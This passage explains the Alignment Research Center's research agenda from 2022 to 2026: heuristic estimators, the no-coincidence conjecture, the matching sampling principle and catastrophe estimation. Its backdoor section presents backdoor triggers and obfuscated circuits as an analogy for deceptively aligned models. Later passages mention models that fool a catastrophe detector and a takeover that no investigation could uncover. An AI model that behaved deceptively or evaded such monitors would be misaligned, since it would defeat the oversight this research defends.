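The researchers tried this on the average value of a product of $n$ random variables that have mean zero and jointly follow a normal distribution. This is one of the simplest estimation problems for which nobody has a fast method, and it isolates the difficulty with multiplication in a circuit. (Additions are easy, because estimates add up.) The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. Each way contributes the product of the covariances of its pairs, where a covariance measures how strongly two variables move together. With four variables there are three terms:

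$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 Z_4] = \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34} + \Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24} + \Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23}.$$

With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms.

In this setting, an argument computes some of the terms, and it can sometimes cover a great many with little computation. Splitting the 20 variables into five groups of four and pairing them only within groups gives $3^5 = 243$ terms, but their total can be computed by multiplying five sums of three terms each. With more variables, the reduction in computation becomes enormous.

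A problem arises when two such arguments are combined. Suppose each covers $a$ terms and $c$ terms belong to both. Adding the two partial sums would count the shared terms twice. Regression corrects for this by weighting each sum by $a/(a+c)$, which is 1 if the arguments share no terms and 1/2 if they cover the same terms. The estimator therefore needs the value of $c$, but the researchers proved that computing this overlap is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

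The proof turns a logical formula into two arguments. One contains a way of pairing the variables for each assignment of true and false, and the other contains every combination of the seven ways to satisfy each clause. The shared pairings correspond exactly to the assignments that satisfy the formula. To combine two partial estimates exactly, the estimator would therefore have to solve the counting problem from the earlier 20-variable example, which heuristic estimation was supposed to make unnecessary.

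This rules out only a fast way of finding the right weighted sum. A cleverer combination might still be accurate and quick to compute. The researchers conjectured that none exists but did not prove this.

The researchers also looked for an approximate answer. Drawing random pairings from one argument and checking how many belong to the other gives an estimate of the overlap. If the arguments are different enough, this quickly produces a nearly accurate combination. But if two exponentially large sets of pairings differ by a single pairing, the method may need exponentially many draws. The researchers thought that a modified form of regression would avoid this but would probably not be self-accurate, and they left the question of an approximate answer open.

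The other case was the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$. Nobody knows a fast way to compute the permanent of a large table.

The presumption of independence gives three different estimates, depending on which rules one ignores. The row estimate takes one entry from each row but ignores the rule about columns, and comes to 10.5 for this table. The column estimate does the reverse and comes to 12. The matrix estimate ignores both rules and comes to 12.5. Regression can combine them here because the researchers could work out the weights for tables of random normal entries. The combined estimate is a positive multiple of the row and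 column estimates minus a positive multiple of the matrix estimate.

That subtraction can produce absurd answers. Take a table of three rows and three columns with a single 1 and eight zeros. The row and column estimates are both zero, because at least one row and one column contain only zeros, but the matrix estimate is slightly above zero. The combined estimate is therefore negative. A table without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. This has a one-line proof, which an estimator that respects proofs should be able to use, but the researchers found no natural way to add it while keeping accuracy. An estimator might pass all the tests by returning one fixed number for every table without negative entries, but it would not use the three estimates it was supposed to combine.

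A sensible way to combine the three estimates is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. This is the same as multiplying the matrix estimate by one correction for the rule about rows and another for the rule about columns. For the small table this gives $10.5 \times 12 / 12.5 = 10.08$, much closer to 10 than any of the three. It is also never negative when the entries aren't. But the researchers knew of no natural distribution of tables over which it is accurate, because accuracy is defined in terms of what one could add to an estimate, and this method multiplies. The definition therefore excludes a method that seems right, while admitting one that gives negative estimates of a quantity that cannot be negative.

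### Why the question stayed open

The researchers rejected accuracy for these reasons and because it requires someone to choose the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, a choice that seems arbitrary. They thought this last objection was perhaps the most serious. A mathematician who estimates the sum of twenty digits does not first decide which family of sums it was drawn from. ARC wanted an estimate that depends only on the expression and the arguments.

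That left the principle without a satisfactory formal version. The researchers still believed that a good estimator, if one exists, must have some property of this kind. They thought it plausible that such a property and the two that had lasted would together determine how the estimator behaves. They also still had not settled whether the estimator itself should notice a misleading, one-sided argument or whether some outside measure of quality should reject it.

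This negative work is useful because it rules out an approach that looks very natural. But the general theory was hardly closer to producing an estimator in October 2024 than it had been two years earlier, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had largely stopped working on it in this form. ARC reported that in 2024 it had mostly pursued activation modelling, building a statistical description of the numbers inside a network and using it to answer questions about the network's behaviour. A crude version would fit a bell curve to the activity of each layer. ARC wanted a far richer family of descriptions, but had not yet found one or a measure by which to train it. This change of direction is better evidence than the paper that the programme was still active, although it may have begun in the months before Christiano left.

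### Backdoors

The September paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), also came out of the earlier period and does not use heuristic estimators. It defines defence against a backdoor as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from some class. The attacker then receives a random input $x^*$, the trigger, and picks a second function $f^*$ from the same class that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender sees either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. To do this, the defender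 relearns the function several times from samples of its behaviour and flags the input if most of the relearned versions disagree with the original on it. With limited time, this still works for any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker who can use any Boolean circuit of reasonable size can scramble the circuits so well that no fast defence does noticeably better than a coin toss. Decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about the input until they reach an answer, allow a defence much faster than learning. The defender flags any input that takes unusually many questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible end points, fewer than one random input in a million gets as far as 30 questions, and an attacker who may change the function on only very few inputs usually has to hide the trigger that deep.

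Christiano and colleagues studied this game because it is an analogy for deceptive alignment. $f$ stands for a model that always cooperates, $f^*$ for a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger for an input, rare in training, on which $f^*$ stops cooperating. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because the attacker has to cope with a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger is not chosen at random. Defences that relearn the function may take advantage of the random trigger, and they also rely on the same kind of learning that produced the deception. The decision-tree defence looks more promising because it examines how the answer was produced, as ARC wants a heuristic argument to do, but it is almost the only defence of its kind. For logical formulas, the obvious equivalent is to look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a backdoored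 formula in which every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. The result about circuits suggests that a network's workings could be too tangled for any fast test, though developers would have a full record of how training produced the model, which the defender in the game lacks.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's other theoretical piece is about whether the explanations its plan needs exist. The idea was already in the 2022 paper, but Neyman gave the exact version in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which came out ten months after Christiano left.

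It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. Nearly all of them believe, for instance, that every digit appears equally often in π. Gowers answers that nobody can see any reason why one digit would appear more often than the others, let alone why the imbalance would not show up in the first million digits. An uneven distribution without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence, and he proposes that such coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

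A reason in this sense need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1, a pattern called Chebyshev's bias. *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes that mathematicians understand heuristically why this should be so, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about primes. ARC hopes to find this kind of explanation for neural networks.

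Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which change a string of bits in steps that can each be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be such a circuit on $3n$ bits. The property $P(C)$ holds if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros.

The conjecture says that there is an algorithm $V$, running in polynomial time (roughly, a feasible time even for large circuits), that takes a circuit $C$ and a string $\pi$, accepts or rejects, and meets two conditions:

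- For every circuit $C$ that has the property, there is a string $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, that makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no string makes $V$ accept.

The string is the explanation and $V$ is the checker. Either condition alone would be trivial to meet, since a checker could accept everything or reject everything.

A short calculation shows why the property should almost never hold by chance. Of the $3n$ bits, $2n$ are free if the last $n$ must be zero, so $2^{2n}$ inputs end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each output has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of ending in $n$ zeros. One would therefore expect about $2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n$ inputs to do what the property forbids. Treating the inputs as independent, the probability that none of them does is

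$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n = 3$ there are 64 such inputs, each with a 1 in 8 chance, and the probability is about 1 in 5,000. With $n = 10$ it is about 1 in $10^{445}$. This calculation uses the presumption of independence, so a heuristic estimator given no arguments about a particular circuit should be almost certain that the property fails.

Some circuits have the property anyway. The simplest flips the last bit, so every input that ends in zero gives an output that ends in one. That explanation is short, and a checker could confirm it at once. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has an explanation, though it may be much more intricate, and that a single checker can confirm all of these explanations.

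The 99% in the second condition separates an explanation from a proof. A stricter version would require $V$ never to accept a circuit that lacks the property. Then $\pi$ would be a proof, and every circuit with the property would have a short one. Any logical formula can be built into a reversible circuit that has the property exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. Short proofs for all such circuits would therefore imply that NP equals coNP, roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false. ARC's version lets $V$ wrongly accept some circuits, as long as it rarely does so on random ones.

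The calculation above also assumes that random reversible circuits scramble their inputs well, which nobody has proved. Replying to comments on the post, Hilton said he thought this very likely. It would follow from a much stronger conjecture that such circuits are practically indistinguishable from a random shuffling of all the strings. He accepted that if the assumption were false, the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture.

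He also explained what should count as a coincidence. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, there are about 1,000 possibilities of that length, and something with a 1% chance should happen in about 10 of them by chance. ARC claims only that there is a reason when such things happen much more often than that. Reversible circuits with the property easily meet this condition. The number of circuits of a given polynomial size grows exponentially, but the chance of having the property shrinks far faster, like $e^{-2^n}$, so for large $n$ not even one circuit of that size should have it by chance.

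A proof of the conjecture would support ARC's hope that a computer can check the reason for a behaviour even when no person could understand it. The proof would show that the strings exist but not how to find them, so it would not give ARC a method. It would also cover only one yes-or-no property of circuits, whereas ARC wants numerical estimates for trained networks.

A refutation would be more damaging. It would mean that every efficient checker either misses some circuit with this very unlikely property, whatever explanation it is given, or accepts too many random circuits. A neural network can imitate a circuit, so some networks would presumably behave in ways that ARC's method could not explain. ARC could still hope that training never produces such networks, but its worst-case approach is meant to avoid relying on such hopes.

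Refuting the conjecture without further assumptions would be very difficult, because it would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which would settle the P versus NP problem. If NP equalled coNP, every circuit with the property would have a short proof that $V$ could check, and the conjecture would be true (assuming the property is rare). A more realistic attempt at refutation would start from an unproven assumption, such as those used in cryptography.

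Neyman argued that the conjecture could be disproved without producing a specific circuit, by showing that every checker must miss some circuit. He was replying to an objection that was roughly that no counterexample could refute the conjecture, because a demonstration that the circuit has the property would itself serve as an explanation. He also reported that ARC had experimented with small reversible circuits built in a way that a commenter had suggested, and that the reason they had the property was immediately obvious. This result agrees with the conjecture but is little evidence for it, since the circuits most likely to violate it are large ones whose structure somebody has hidden.

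The conjecture gave people outside ARC a specific problem to work on. Within weeks, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) offered a proof that the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself under one extra assumption. The computer scientists Dunbar and Aaronson later worked on it too. In 2025, ARC turned to a more concrete aim, which Neyman and colleagues describe as outperforming random sampling.

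## How the stated goal changed between 2022 and 2026

ARC's ultimate aim barely changed between 2022 and 2026, but its ideas about what to build next and how to tell whether it had succeeded changed a great deal. The largest change came in 2025, while Christiano was working for the government. ARC moved from looking for a general theory of heuristic arguments to trying to beat random sampling at estimating the average output of a neural network.

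### Looking for a measure of success, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues wanted to formalise the whole range of heuristic arguments that mathematicians use. To gauge that range, they sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously, since they had no formal way to catch themselves accepting a bad argument. An estimator would pass their test if it agreed with arguments like these and could not be fooled by misleading ones.

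In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* set out a three-step plan for neural networks. ARC would define explanations formally, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour happened because of a particular explanation. ARC regarded finding the explanations as the main technical risk and expected significant progress on the other two steps within six months.

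By June 2024 ARC had an informal way of saying what makes one explanation better than another. Hilton presented it in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Surprise accounting measures how surprising a behaviour remains once somebody has explained it, and adds a charge for every coincidence that the explanation itself relies on:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

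An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, or 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits. A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This explanation takes 1 bit to state, because the gate could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(4/3)$, or about 106.25 bits, which brings the total to 107.25 bits.

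The NOT gates in one half also follow a fixed pattern relative to those in the other, across 15 pairs of connections. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits. It implies that the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, so the probability of TRUE rises from 75% to about 78%, and the total falls only to 107.17 bits. But wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this takes another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates, and shows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE, which leaves no surprise and brings the total down to 23 bits.

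Hilton had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the rest from it, which fixes 23 binary choices. Making those choices by coin toss would produce this arrangement about once in 8 million attempts. The explanation therefore accounts for exactly as much surprise as the construction introduced. When the two match, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation.

ARC hoped to use this score to search for explanations. While a network was training, gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by many small adjustments, would also adjust an explanation to lower its total surprise. The score also works sensibly for facts that a network has memorised, because a plain list of them is good enough if no explanation scores better.

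The weakness is that the score depends on what else the circuit could have been. An OR gate takes 1 bit to specify if the only alternative was an AND gate, but 4 bits if the designer chose from all sixteen two-input gates. The alternatives for the weights of a trained network are not obvious. Four months later, ARC still called the framework informal, with many details missing.

In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center published a map of its whole programme, with arrows showing where solving one problem should help with another. The arrows start at heuristic explanations and lead to low probability estimation and to "mechanism distinction", which means telling whether a model produced an output in the normal way or an abnormal one. Mechanistic anomaly detection and safe distillation are both ways of doing this. Low probability estimation and mechanism distinction then lead to keeping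 a model aligned on unfamiliar inputs and to getting it to report what it knows, and from there to alignment in general.

The map shows how ARC's papers fit together, but not how good an estimator would have to be. ARC listed seven open subproblems alongside the map, including how to measure the quality of an explanation and what form an explanation should take. ARC was then modelling the activity inside networks with probability distributions, but it suspected that some explanations did not correspond to any distribution.

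Neyman and colleagues later wrote that before 2025 ARC had "no particular benchmark" for judging its methods. The 2022 paper had proposed the large private collection of test cases as a benchmark, but the later remark suggests that ARC never adopted it as its standard.

### The matching sampling principle

The new goal starts from a simple scheme for training a model not to do anything catastrophic. Developers build a detector, perhaps from other AI systems, that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They keep adjusting a distribution of inputs to make catastrophes as common as possible, while adjusting the model to make them as rare as possible. Both adjustments require an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, but if catastrophes are rare, sampling will usually give an estimate of zero. Some of the relevant inputs may also be impossible for a tester to produce.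 For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular number that is too large for anyone to factor.

Neyman and colleagues illustrate how knowing a system's structure could help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to find one, but estimating the three conditions separately would need at least a million inputs each, or 3 million in all. With so few inputs, at least one condition would probably never show up. A decent estimate would need about a hundred times as many, but direct sampling would also need a hundred times more. The example is not a fully mechanistic estimate, because it still uses sampling for each condition.

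The matching sampling principle is ARC's attempt to say what an estimator with a full understanding of a network's structure should achieve. Let $M$ be an architecture, meaning the layout of a network, and $\theta$ its weights. The resulting network $M_\theta$, which here includes the catastrophe detector, takes a string $x$ of random bits and returns a number. The task is to estimate its average, $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$. In its first form the principle says that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and that every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of $\theta$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the estimate $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon)$ meets three conditions:

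- **Time.** It takes at most $O\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$, which is, up to a constant factor, the time needed to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
- **Error.** Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$, which is the mean squared error of an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs.
- **Method.** It is mechanistic.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the estimator may take about as long as 100 runs of the network. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error may be at most 0.0025, which means the estimate may be off by at most 0.05.

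The order of the requirements means that a single estimator must work for the whole architecture. Only $\pi$, the explanation, depends on the weights, and the same $\pi$ has to work at every level of precision. Neyman and colleagues limit the length of $\pi$ because they want developers to learn it alongside the weights, and a much longer explanation would slow this down. They also think that any object's structure has a description about as short as the object, because having much more structure than that would be an outrageous coincidence.

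Deduction might keep up with sampling, which works on any network without understanding it, by finding the structure behind a network's average output. Neyman and colleagues consider a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output appears to be 0.5 but is actually 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A gap that size is too large to arise by chance, so some structure must be responsible. For example, several gates might share an input. $\pi$ can include this fact, which lets the estimator correct for it without running the circuit.

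Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations give a 1 for no particular reason. Then $\pi$ can contain only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator should use its time to try the combinations, and assume 0.5 for any it does not reach.

This second case shows why ARC promises only to match sampling. If there is time to try 512 of the 1,024 combinations, sampling has a mean squared error of about 0.0005 and the estimator has about a quarter of that. The estimator's advantage is smallest at this point. With less time, its default guess of 0.5 is much better than a small sample, and with more time, it has nearly finished. A fourfold improvement is useful, but it would not reveal a catastrophe that happens once in $10^{18}$ inputs. ARC hopes that an estimator that does at least as well as sampling for any weights will do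 far better on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure, but the principle does not imply this.

### Advice that contains the answer

Neyman and colleagues point out an obvious flaw in their first version. Whoever writes $\pi$ knows the weights and has plenty of room, so they can write down the network's average output, which is a single number. The estimator can then copy that number and meet the limits on time and error for every $\varepsilon$ without any understanding of the network.

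Their solution is to ask a question that the author of $\pi$ can't foresee. The network now takes two inputs, a context $c$ and the random bits $x$, and the estimator has to estimate the average over $x$ for a context it has only just received. The context could be the first half of an input, for example, and $x$ the second half. The author of $\pi$ knows $\theta$ but not $c$. The limits on time and length stay the same, and the condition on error becomes

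$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

A context of 100 bits allows about $10^{30}$ different questions, far too many for $\pi$ to list all the answers. $\pi$ could list the answers for a ten-bit context, but the principle also has to hold for architectures with long contexts.

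In the revised statement, which is the one ARC is willing to endorse, the estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. The context could itself be a computer program that the network runs, and $\pi$ can't contain advice about a program chosen later. Requiring accuracy for every context would therefore mean estimating the behaviour of the worst possible program with no advice.

Another version of the goal omits $\varepsilon$. A modified network that runs the original on $m$ inputs and averages the results has $1/m$ of the original's variance. Matching one run of the modified network therefore amounts to matching $m$ runs of the original, provided one estimator works for every $m$.

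A more ambitious version replaces the network with a universal computer. Here $\theta$ can be any program, stopped after a million steps, and one estimator has to handle every program when given suitable advice. Programs can simulate networks, so this would establish the principle for all architectures. In a related version, the program is the random context and the estimator gets no advice. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the estimator has to approach the right answer for every program, and would presumably have to search for each program's structure by itself. Neyman and colleagues call this claim "arguably bold". It is about as general as anything in the 2022 paper, so ARC had not given up its old ambition when it chose a narrower problem.

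If structure always allows a shorter description, one possible approach is to make $\pi$ a compressed version of the program, from which the estimator can quickly rebuild the original. ARC would then need an estimator only for programs that nobody can compress any further, and it hopes that a method for random programs would work on those.

### Finding the explanation during training

The revised principle says only that an explanation exists, which is not much use to a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ starts from a random seed $s$, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training data, and produces the weights $T(s)$. An explaining algorithm $E$ starts from the same seed and produces the explanation $E(s)$. It may take at most a constant multiple of the time that $T$ takes. The error now has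 to be small on average over seeds as well as contexts. For a seed $s$ and a context $c$, let $\mu_s(c)$ and $\sigma_s^2(c)$ be the mean and variance of the trained network's output over random $x$, and let $g_s(c)$ be the estimate that $\mathbb{G}_M$ makes from the weights $T(s)$ and the explanation $E(s)$. The condition is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[(g_s(c) - \mu_s(c))^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\sigma_s^2(c)\big].$$

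In effect, $E$ tracks the training run and adds to the explanation whenever training adds structure to the network. If explaining takes as long as training, the developer's computing bill roughly doubles, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. The earlier version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so $T$ can choose the worst possible weights and $E$ can choose the most helpful advice.

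One part of the new goal, learning the explanation alongside the model, goes back to 2022, when Christiano still led ARC. ARC reasoned that if an explanation is no larger than the model, randomly searching for the explanation should take no longer than randomly searching for the model. It knew that explanations are sometimes larger. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit into about 200 bits, but explaining some regularity in the grid might require a particular pattern of 250 cells. However, a pattern that matters should turn up often enough in the grid for a search to find it with about as much computation as running the simulation takes. ARC called this plausible but had no proof. In 2025 it turned the hope into an exact condition.

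Winer also argues for watching the training because a finished network may be hopeless to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, they would be just as hard to analyse. The 2024 result on backdoored circuits gave similar grounds for concern. An observer who watched the whole training could record each piece of structure as it appeared.

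The new version also drops one of the hardest requirements of 2022, that an estimator should be robust to misleading arguments. Neyman and colleagues do not require $\mathbb{G}_M$ to check that $\pi$ is true. They imagine a training algorithm that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can report this from the training run but has no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to accept it without checking. They allow this because the limit on error applies to $T$ and $E$ together. An estimator that verified its advice would need extra time proportional to the number of weights, or about a billion times longer for a network with a billion weights. The change makes the problem much easier, but developers now have to trust the explaining algorithm.

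### "Mechanistic" still has no definition

The principle is a bold claim because its third condition requires the estimator to be mechanistic. Without that condition it would be trivial, since ARC set the other two to match sampling, which therefore meets them with no advice, at least on average over its random draws. ARC still can't define "mechanistic". Neyman and colleagues admit that their statement is therefore not fully formal, though they say their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough for it to guide their research. Outsiders can check whether one of ARC's algorithms keeps up with sampling, either by a proof or by running it, but whether the algorithm is mechanistic remains a matter of judgement.

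Mechanistic reasoning can look strange, as ARC's example shows. A circuit has 20 input bits, and the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs but has no explanation that would change its estimate for the other inputs. If the circuit always outputs 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator should give the right answer only when it has that explanation.

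Winer states the rule more generally, saying that an estimator should never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the whole network, any part of it, and anything calculated from it. His example is estimating the average of the function $\lambda$ over all the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. The function is $+1$ for a number with an even number of prime factors and $-1$ for a number with an odd number. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers and the values add up to 40. Sampling divides by 1,000 and returns 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the unchecked values cancel out, so it divides by $2^{30}$ and returns about 0.00000004.

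Both methods could have picked the 1,000 numbers at random. Neyman and colleagues had offered the absence of random sampling as a rough guide to what is mechanistic, but noted that this guide was not entirely correct. Winer's account shows why, because it allows a mechanistic estimator to choose at random where to look, as long as the estimator doesn't treat what it finds there as typical of the rest.

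Winer also connects the idea to deceptive alignment. He sees the aim as breaking a large, frightening object into pieces that can't jointly deceive the person studying it. A single neuron is too simple to deceive anybody, but neurons act together, so studying them one at a time would miss a deception that involved many of them. The pieces therefore have to be independent as well as simple. Winer doubts that this is a complete account, and warns that readers will not fully grasp the concept from his post.

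### The agenda in 2026

Winer's June 2026 post describes how these ideas would fit together. Developers would monitor a model's training for new structure, convert that structure into advice, and use the advice to improve a mechanistic estimator. Given a description of the inputs the model will face, the estimator would give the probability of a catastrophe, even if no one had ever seen a catastrophic output. Developers would then train the model to make that estimate as small as possible.

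This plan needs estimators for many kinds of network. ARC has made the most progress on this part of the plan, mainly on networks with random weights. Winer thinks this work suits outsiders well, because ARC can give each academic a type of computation they already understand. ARC was still learning something new from each architecture it tried.

ARC's work on turning structure into advice is much less developed. Its best guess is that the advice should be some form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This is small for a long run of zeros but large for random digits, even though they have no structure worth describing. ARC is therefore also interested in sophistication, which counts only the structured part of a string. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program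 containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, but only by repeating the whole training run. The advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. He writes that good small examples would be a big success and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

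The principle also doesn't cover real data, because it assumes random inputs and nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. Winer would allow sampling here, because training has shaped the model to look good to people and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the outside world that way unless somebody has tampered with the data. So one could learn the distribution of inputs from samples and then work out mechanistically what the model does with those inputs.

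In simple cases this is already more accurate than running the model on every sample. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean whose true value is 1, and the model squares its input. Squaring each of $T$ samples and averaging the results has a mean squared error of $6/T$. Estimating the mean from the samples and using it to calculate the average square has an error of about $4/T$. ARC had spent very little time on this problem, but by June 2026 Winer saw a series of definite technical questions in it.

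Christiano kept this direction when he came back. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and train against those predictions. He bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and, with much less confidence, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

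Christiano also stated the goal more ambitiously than Neyman and colleagues, who asked for an estimator that does at least as well as plain random sampling. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he attributes to ARC the conjecture that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method as computing time grows. This is harder to achieve because the best empirical method for a rare event is usually far better than plain sampling.

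### What narrowed and what receded

| Statement | Ultimate aim | Immediate target | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, November 2022 | Check complex reasoning where proof is impossible, including about AI systems | One estimator for any mathematical quantity, starting with Boolean circuits | Agreement with accepted heuristic arguments, even when misleading ones are added |
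| ARC on surprise accounting, June 2024 | Verify that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations | An algorithm that finds explanations while the network trains | The lowest total surprise, in bits |
| Alignment Research Center, October 2024 | AI systems that try to do what their operators want, however capable they become | Explanations that help with low probability estimation and mechanism distinction | None; measuring quality is an open problem |
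| Neyman and colleagues, November 2025 | Prevent catastrophic misalignment | Mechanistic estimates of a network's average output | At least as accurate as sampling in the same time |
| Winer, June 2026 | Train powerful AI systems against an estimate of how often they would cause a catastrophe | Estimators for more architectures, and ways to turn structure into advice | At least as accurate as sampling; for structure, small examples that ARC fully understands |
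| *Returning to ARC*, summer 2026 | Reduce the risk that AI systems escape human control | Automatic and efficient explanations of trained networks | Better estimates than empirical methods, including on questions that sampling can't answer |

The immediate target narrowed most sharply between the third and fourth rows. ARC went from seeking any kind of explanation to estimating one kind of number, and it adopted its first test of success, which a method can fail in an experiment. ARC could then say that a particular problem was solved, as it soon did for several kinds of random network. But passing this test shows less than success in 2022 would have, because an algorithm can beat sampling on random networks without helping anybody understand a trained one. Christiano's version, in the last row, widens the target again.

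The Alignment Research Center's ultimate aim stayed the same. In June 2026 it still described its mission as aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. Deduction was also central from the start.

ARC also never expected people to read its explanations. In 2022 it thought that finding an explanation a person could understand was probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. Neyman and colleagues wrote that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. When a commenter asked Christiano in 2026 what an explanation of a chess program would look like, he replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. The explanation would not teach anybody the rules of chess or include a statement that the program was not trying to win, but the predicted chance of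 winning would drop in games where the program wasn't trying.

Telling apart different causes of the same observation was ARC's main strategy in late 2022, but it later became less prominent. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applied this strategy to a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* worked through a simpler version, in which scientists want to know whether a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, caused a pair of readings or the readings were a coincidence.

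Neyman and colleagues mentioned anomaly detection only in a footnote to their November 2025 post, though they still planned to use it against models that fool the catastrophe detector. In June 2026 Winer listed it as optional and mostly set aside. He wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. Anomaly detection was one of the two steps on which ARC had expected, in 2022, to make significant progress within six months. According to Winer, the question of what a model should be aligned to once the tools exist was even more neglected, and ARC had recently spent very little time on it.

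Christiano confirmed the change. He still believes explanations will help define loss functions (the scores that training is meant to lower) based on the causes of what people observe, not just the observations. But he wrote that ARC had not spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all would probably be the main obstacle.

That order of work makes sense, since a method that depends on explanations is useless without them. But it leaves the original camera problem unsolved. An estimator that perfectly matched the principle would give how often the detector reports a catastrophe, which differs from how often one happens if the model can fool the detector. Christiano suggests asking instead how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if people investigated. He thinks answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants. They would still miss a takeover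 that no investigation could uncover, and for that case he expects ARC to have to return to the causes behind the observations.

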